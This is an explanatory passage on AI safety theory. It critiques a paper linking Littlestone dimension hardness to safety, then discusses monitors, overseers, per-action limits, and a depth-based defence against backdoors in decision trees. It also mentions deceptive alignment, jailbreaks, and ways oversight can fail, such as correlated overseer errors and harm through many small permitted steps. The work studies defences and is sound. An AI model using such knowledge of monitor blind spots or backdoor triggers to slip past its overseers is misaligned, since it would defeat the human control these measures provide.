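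Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply this to a language model answering a request that its developers have restricted. They list the safe responses in a table that records which tokens each response contains. They treat the model as a learner that predicts, as it writes, whether each token belongs to the safest response. The best possible bound on its mistakes is then the table's Littlestone dimension.

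Spelda and Stritecky combine this with a theorem from *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017). If a standard logic problem takes exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the dimension of every such table, even to within a certain constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can efficiently predict how many mistakes the model will make. They think this may help safety, since attackers face the same difficulty, provided developers keep the safe responses private.

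The theorem is sound, but its conclusion does not carry over well to practice, because a loose bound is always available even when a tight one is hard to find. Littlestone's dimension is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in the class. For a million safe responses, the best learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, which anyone can work out by counting the responses. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) strengthens the hardness result, showing under somewhat stronger assumptions that no efficient method can do essentially better than this kind of crude bound on every table.

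The hardness result also concerns worst-case tables. Computing the dimension exactly for a hard table of size n takes about n^(log n) steps, or about 10^120 when n is a million, which is infeasible. But nobody has shown that the safe responses of an actual model form a hard table. In their argument about attackers, Spelda and Stritecky have the developer generate the safe responses from an encoded logic problem, which is not how developers write refusals.

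Manurangsi and Rubinstein warn that their result does not clearly make any particular application intractable. It rules out an efficient learner that can always state its exact worst-case number of mistakes in advance, but not an efficient learner that makes as few mistakes as possible. It also implies that an adversary cannot efficiently find the worst sequence of questions. This gives some support to the idea that attacks are hard, but an attacker needs only one harmful response. Spelda and Stritecky cite automated attacks that find prompts for such responses, and some of these prompts work on several models.

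The number of mistaken tokens is a poor measure of safety. "Take the blue pills, not the red ones" and "Take the red pills, not the blue ones" give opposite instructions, but their rows in the table are identical because they contain the same words. Online learning theory also requires someone to correct the model after every token, which nobody does when the model is in use.

The supporting evidence is a handful of prompts. Spelda and Stritecky asked GPT-4o what follows from the hardness of Littlestone's dimension, and chose one sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe answer. GPT-4o began its answer with that sentence when they attached the paper, but not when they only named it. Three other models also reproduced the sentence from the attached paper. This shows that models can copy from an attached document. Spelda and Stritecky took the sentence's length, 13 tokens,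 as the limit on mistakes, but a class needs at least 8,192 different responses to have a Littlestone's dimension of 13.

A team can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to restricted requests by sampling such requests, without knowing the Littlestone dimension. A variant of the dimension may still be useful. AISI asks whether one based on Kosoy's ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may predict several labels at once, could be extended to deep networks and used to predict how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

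### Reducing the harm from the remaining errors

A team that cannot rule out failures can try to catch them before they do damage, for example by having the system abstain whenever a monitor flags an input. But even accurate monitors raise many false alarms. In the example with a VC dimension of 100, the backdoor defender may reject up to 0.1% of ordinary inputs. For a system that takes 100 million actions a day, that is up to 100,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at a minute each would take about 208 people working eight-hour days. Abstaining every time without review would avoid this work, but only makes sense where doing nothing is safe, which rules out cases like a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

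Overseers can also judge actions before they take effect. AISI asks whether developers could apply techniques like online training to candidate actions while the system is running, so that it learns from bad proposals without anyone carrying them out. If an overseer misses 1% of bad proposals, and its errors are unrelated to the system's, it would reduce 100 failures a day to one. This condition is hard to meet because an overseer trained on similar data may miss exactly the failures the system produces.

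Limits on what one action can do depend less on good judgement. In Christiano's formula, halving ρ halves the shortfall, and so does retraining twice as fast. If an agent can spend at most $100 per action without approval, 100 failures a day cost at most $10,000. Such limits can turn some high-stakes settings into low-stakes ones, but a system could still do harm through many small, permitted steps. AISI would like theorems that connect an adversary's power to the most harm a system's mistakes could cause.

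For some restricted classes of model, people can define and check the worst case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. An inspector can check every leaf of a 1,000-leaf tree and confirm that none of them approves a dangerous dose, even if there are 2^100 possible inputs.

Trees also allow a much faster backdoor defence than voting. When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues have the defender run the tree once and reject the input if it ends at an unusually deep leaf. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2^−20, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 ends at depth 20 or deeper. Suppose the backdoor may change at most 2^−40 of all answers. If the trigger ended at depth 19 or less in both the original and backdoored trees, they would disagree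 on at least 2^−38 of inputs, which exceeds that limit. The trigger must therefore end at depth 20 or deeper in at least one of them. This is almost always the backdoored tree, because the trigger is a random input to the original and so rarely ends that deep there.

They call this defence *mechanistic* because it uses how the tree reaches its answer instead of comparing the answer with a learned prediction. They think such defences might transfer better to deceptive alignment, if a defender could recognize the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training. Few mechanistic defences exist so far, and none exist for large networks. Developers of large networks mostly rely on adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model on them. AISI notes that this can generalize poorly and make the model less capable at ordinary tasks, and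 asks whether anyone can prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the probability of the remaining jailbreaks.

A team can also combine the two kinds of model. A large network could propose drug doses, while a small decision tree that people have checked leaf by leaf decides whether the pump may deliver them. The worst-case guarantee then covers every dose the pump delivers, however the network behaves, but only for dangers that are detectable from the tree's inputs. A tree whose inputs are the patient's weight and the proposed dose can block a hundredfold overdose, but it can't detect that the network has chosen the wrong drug.
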